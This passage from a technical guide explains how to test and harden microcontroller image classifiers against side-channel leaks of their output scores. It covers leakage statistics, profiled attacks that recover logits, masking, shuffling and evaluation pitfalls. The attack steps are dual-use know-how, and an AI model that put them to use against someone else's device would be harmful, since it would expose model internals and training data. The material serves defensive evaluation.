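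A test that inserts scores just before argmax does not cover the last layer, where the scores first appear. To test that layer, the tester can run the normal software on many images, calculate each image's logits on a computer and sort the traces afterwards. Goodwill and colleagues do this for encryption by splitting the traces according to each bit of an intermediate value. For ten 8-bit logits, this method requires 80 comparisons, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm.

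Sorting real images is less precise than setting the scores directly. Images with high confidence may also be brighter or less cluttered, so a difference in the early layers would not show that the scores leak. High logits are rare in a trained network, as Coqueret and Sentieys found, so some groups may be too small. The tester should compare only images with the same label and focus on the end of the trace.

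Concentrating on the end also saves a lot of work. When Dubey and colleagues tested a complete prediction on their masked circuit, the two million traces filled about 28 terabytes. Recording them took a week, and calculating a single plot of t took another three days.

### Leaks that do not change the average

The t-test compares averages, which masking with two shares keeps equal. Schneider and Moradi (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, explain how to extend the test to such cases. The tester squares the readings, or multiplies readings from two instants together, before applying the test, as in the second-order attacks on masking.

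Multiplying pairs of readings involves many more comparisons. A trace with 10,000 instants has about 50 million pairs, so a threshold of 4.5 would produce about 340 false alarms. Raising the threshold to about 6.1 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% but makes small leaks harder to detect.

Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose replacing the t-test for neural networks with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. The tester combines the readings from both groups, n from each, and sorts them from lowest to highest. Mᵢ is the number of readings from the first group among the lowest i. The test statistic is

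A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i × (2n − i))

with i running from 1 to 2n − 1. If the two distributions are the same, about half of the lowest i readings should come from each group, so 2Mᵢ − i stays close to zero. The divisor is smallest at the two ends, which makes the test sensitive to differences among extreme readings. Mikulec and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same rate of false alarms as 4.5 does for the t-test.

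If both groups average 10 but have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1, the t-test should find no difference, however many traces the tester takes. With 10,000 normally distributed readings per group, A² should be about 13, which counts as a leak. The A² test can also detect differences in the shape of the distribution when the average and variance are the same.

The researchers tried it on a Cortex-M4 running part of an MNIST classifier. The program calculated only the first neuron of the first hidden layer, in 32-bit floating point, and used the protected shuffle by Puškáč and colleagues to randomise the order of the neuron's 784 multiplications. The two groups differed in a single pixel, and each had 25,000 traces. In all four versions of the experiment, A² stayed above its threshold from about 20,000 traces per group, while t generally remained close to 4.5.

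In one version that they examined in detail, t never crossed the threshold, but A² did at three of the 108,300 instants. That is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce 0.7 crossings on average, but a follow-up attack gives better evidence. Mikulec and colleagues multiplied together the readings from two instants at which A² peaked, and recovered the exponent of one weight using 50,000 traces. The same attack failed with two instants chosen by the t-test. However, they assumed that the weight lay between −0.5 and 0.5 in steps of 0.0001, which leaves only 14 possible exponents.

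The study did not test the output layer, masked code or 8-bit numbers. It also did not compare the Anderson–Darling test with the older t-test on squared readings. In the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1, that t-test would give a t of about 9, twice its threshold and so a clearer result than an A² of 13. The Anderson–Darling test is a useful addition because it needs no new traces, but it examines one instant at a time, so it can miss a leak that appears only when the tester combines two instants.

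Mikulec and colleagues also tried Pearson's chi-squared test, which sorts the readings into bins and compares the counts. The number of bins that gave the strongest result varied from 10 to 50 between experiments, so a tester would have to try several numbers and allow for the extra false alarms from repeated testing.

### From a detected leak to recovered scores

A failed leakage test does not show how serious the leak is. *Rosita* (2019), an earlier paper on leaks in encryption code, notes that such a result reveals little about whether an attacker could exploit the leak. A device might leak one bit about the runner-up's score, or all ten logits. To find out, the tester has to try to recover the scores.

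The attack by Coqueret and Sentieys is a good model for this test:

1. Record profiling traces on one board with known scores, spread evenly over all possible values.
2. Train several kinds of attack on them, including templates and a neural network.
3. Record new traces on a second board and try to recover its scores.
4. Repeat with more traces per input, up to the number a real attacker could collect.

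The tester should report how often the attack recovers each logit, all ten logits together, the ranking of the classes and the margin between the top two. Each figure needs a baseline, because if one class has a stored logit of −30 on 60% of inputs, an attack could be right 60% of the time for that logit by always guessing −30, without using the traces. For a device whose training data is sensitive, the tester should also attempt membership inference directly, because Sanjaya and Mishra's attack worked without recovering the scores.

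During profiling, the tester can also record the random order of a shuffle or the random shares of a masked value, as an attacker could on their own board.

A failed recovery attempt also shows only that the attacks the tester tried did not work. A better choice of readings or a different statistical model might succeed, as happened with the tenth logit in Coqueret and Sentieys's experiment. The leakage test is broader because it checks for any difference between the groups without assuming a particular attack.

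Whitnall and Oswald expect attacks to need fewer traces than the leakage test, because an attacker can combine measurements from many instants and use knowledge of how the chip leaks, whereas the basic t-test looks at each instant separately. An attack might therefore succeed with 100,000 traces on a device that passed the test with a million.

### Protecting a ten-class classifier step by step

Consider a microcontroller that sorts images into ten classes, uses 8-bit logits and displays only a label. It runs a single program, and no one can install another.

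The manufacturer should first decide how many traces the device must withstand. An attacker recording ten traces per second for a week would collect about 6 million. If the product needs only one prediction per second, the software can enforce that limit, which reduces the total to about 600,000. The limit also slows an attacker who uses only labels. The 26,000 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a softmax regression model would take about seven hours instead of 43 minutes.

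Before changing anything, the tester runs all three score comparisons on the unprotected device. These tests should fail clearly. If they do not, the equipment probably cannot detect the leak, and later passes would not show that a defence works.

**Dropping softmax** removes the loop from which Coqueret and Sentieys read the logits. The tester checks that the compiled program no longer contains the function and that the device still labels a set of test images correctly. The device should still fail the power test, because the last layer stores the logits and argmax reads them.

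To make argmax constant-time, the developer removes branches that depend on secret data from argmax and the hidden layers, then checks the machine code and cycle counts. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on statistical tests for timing leaks, describes dudect, a tool that applies Welch's t-test to running times and keeps measuring until it gets a positive result. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, so the tester should confirm any positive result with new measurements.

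If the attacker can only send inputs and time the answers, the manufacturer can stop here. The device will still fail the power test, but this attacker cannot measure power.

**Shuffling the classes** is a low-overhead next step if someone might briefly get a probe near the device. The random order has to cover the last layer as well as argmax. In the comparison between groups with different confidence, only one of the ten scores differs. By the earlier arithmetic for shuffling, the test should therefore need about 100 times as many traces at any one position, or about ten times as many if the tester adds the readings from all ten positions.

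After this step, the device will probably pass the comparison with two swapped scores, but the result can be misleading. Both groups contain the same ten scores in random order, so the average reading at each position is the same. An attacker who can read the order can still match the scores to their classes. The tester should therefore split the traces by order, for example into runs that started with class 3 and runs that started with any other class. If the readings taken while the device creates or uses the order differ between these groups, the order leaks.

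**The manufacturer should mask the scores if an attacker can get hold of the device.** Shuffling alone is not enough against someone who can keep the product for days and buy another one for profiling. Masking only the last layer and argmax adds the least overhead, but it fails if the attacker can read the last layer's inputs and knows its weights. If the manufacturer cannot rule that out, it has to mask the network from the input onwards.

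The masked device needs four tests:

1. With the random number generator off, the t-test should fail.
2. With the generator on, the t-test should pass with as many traces as the attacker could collect.
3. A test that combines two shares will probably fail eventually. The tester notes how many traces this takes.
4. A profiled attack, trained with known shares, should not recover the scores within the attacker's limit.

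If the third or fourth test succeeds too early, the manufacturer can add a third share, keep the shuffle to increase the noise, or limit the number of predictions further. If none of these is practical, the manufacturer should assume that an attacker with a probe can read the scores.

Testing after each change shows whether it helped and whether it undid an earlier one. Adding a shuffle, for example, may change how the compiler translates the constant-time comparison.

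### What each defence leaves exposed

Each row of this table includes the defences in the rows above it. The middle columns show what each attacker can still learn.

| Defence | Attacker who only sends queries | Attacker with software on the same chip | Attacker with a probe | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only output | Labels, and hints about the scores from response times | Scores or their ranking, through timing, caches or power sensors | Scores, inputs, neuron states and weights | Users see no confidence score |
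| No softmax | Labels and the timing of argmax and the hidden layers | The same, plus any power readings | Logits in the last layer and argmax, and everything in earlier layers | None if the product needs only a label |
| Constant-time code throughout | Labels | Any power readings | Much the same as before, including the comparisons in argmax | Usually a little running time, and a check of every new build |
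| Shuffled last layer and argmax | Labels | Power readings, which are harder to use | The values of the scores, and their classes if the order leaks | Random numbers and a little time |
| Masking from the input to the label | Labels | Combined readings of several shares, if the sensors are precise enough | Combined readings of several shares, especially on a quiet chip | Much more time, memory or chip area, and many random numbers |

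None of these defences stops an attacker from training a copy on the labels. Limiting the number of predictions slows that attack, and reducing overfitting limits what the labels reveal about the training data.

### Common errors in evaluation

- **Testing only the first layer.** This layer is convenient because the tester knows its inputs, and Mikulec and colleagues measured just one of its neurons. But the scores do not exist until the last layer, so a pass in the first says nothing about them.
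- **Taking too few traces.** A tester who stops as soon as the device passes has tested only a very impatient attacker. The number should come from the attacker's likely access to the device, and the tester should fix it before recording begins.
- **Trusting equipment that cannot detect a leak.** Goodwill (2017), in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*, lists disconnected wires, amplifiers that nobody switched on and probes that moved. He recommends showing that the same setup detects a known leak, for example with the countermeasures disabled.
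- **Matching traces to the wrong inputs.** If the records slip by one place and the two groups alternate at random, about half the traces end up in the wrong group. The averages become almost equal, and a leaking device passes.
- **Recording one group after the other.** The chip and the oscilloscope warm up during a long session, which can create a difference that has nothing to do with the scores. Alternating between the groups at random prevents this.
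- **Misreading a pass as a probability of security.** Dubey and colleagues describe their masked design as secure "with 99.99% confidence" because t stayed within 4.5. That percentage concerns false alarms on a device that does not leak. The chance of missing a real leak depends on its size and on the number of traces.
- **Relying on a certificate for encryption.** ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) does not cover classifiers, even on a chip whose encryption has passed. It also warns that its closed-box tests can support only low to medium assurance and that better-equipped attackers may succeed against a device that passed.
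- **Testing only a special build.** A version with inserted scores and a trigger signal is useful for finding leaks, but the compiler may produce different code for the product. The last round of tests should use the software that customers will receive.
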